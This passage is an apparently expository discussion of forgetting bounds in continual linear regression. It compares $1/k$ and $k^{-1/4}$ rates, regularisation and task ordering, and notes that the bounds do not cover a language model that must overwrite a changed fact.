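
where $R$ is the largest factor by which any $X_m$ can lengthen a vector. If $R$ and the length of $w_{\text{all}}$ are both 1, forgetting is at most 0.01 after 1,000 tasks. At a rate of $k^{-1/4}$, ignoring constants, the same guarantee would take 100 million.

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* that no method can improve on $1/k$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case, because some tasks may not have appeared yet. They reached $1/k$ by penalising how far the weights move on each task and strengthening the penalty over time. Taking fewer and fewer gradient steps per task also gives this rate. At the time, only $k^{-1/4}$ had been proved for plain training. Newer proofs show that random task order alone gives $1/k$, though a penalty might still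 lower the constant.

Random task order is hard to improve on. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) shows that choosing the next task greedily can fail catastrophically when each task appears only once, and proposes mixing greedy and random choices instead.

All these upper bounds assume that one weight vector solves every task. No such vector exists when a language model learns a changed fact, because the new answer conflicts with the old one, which the model is supposed to forget.
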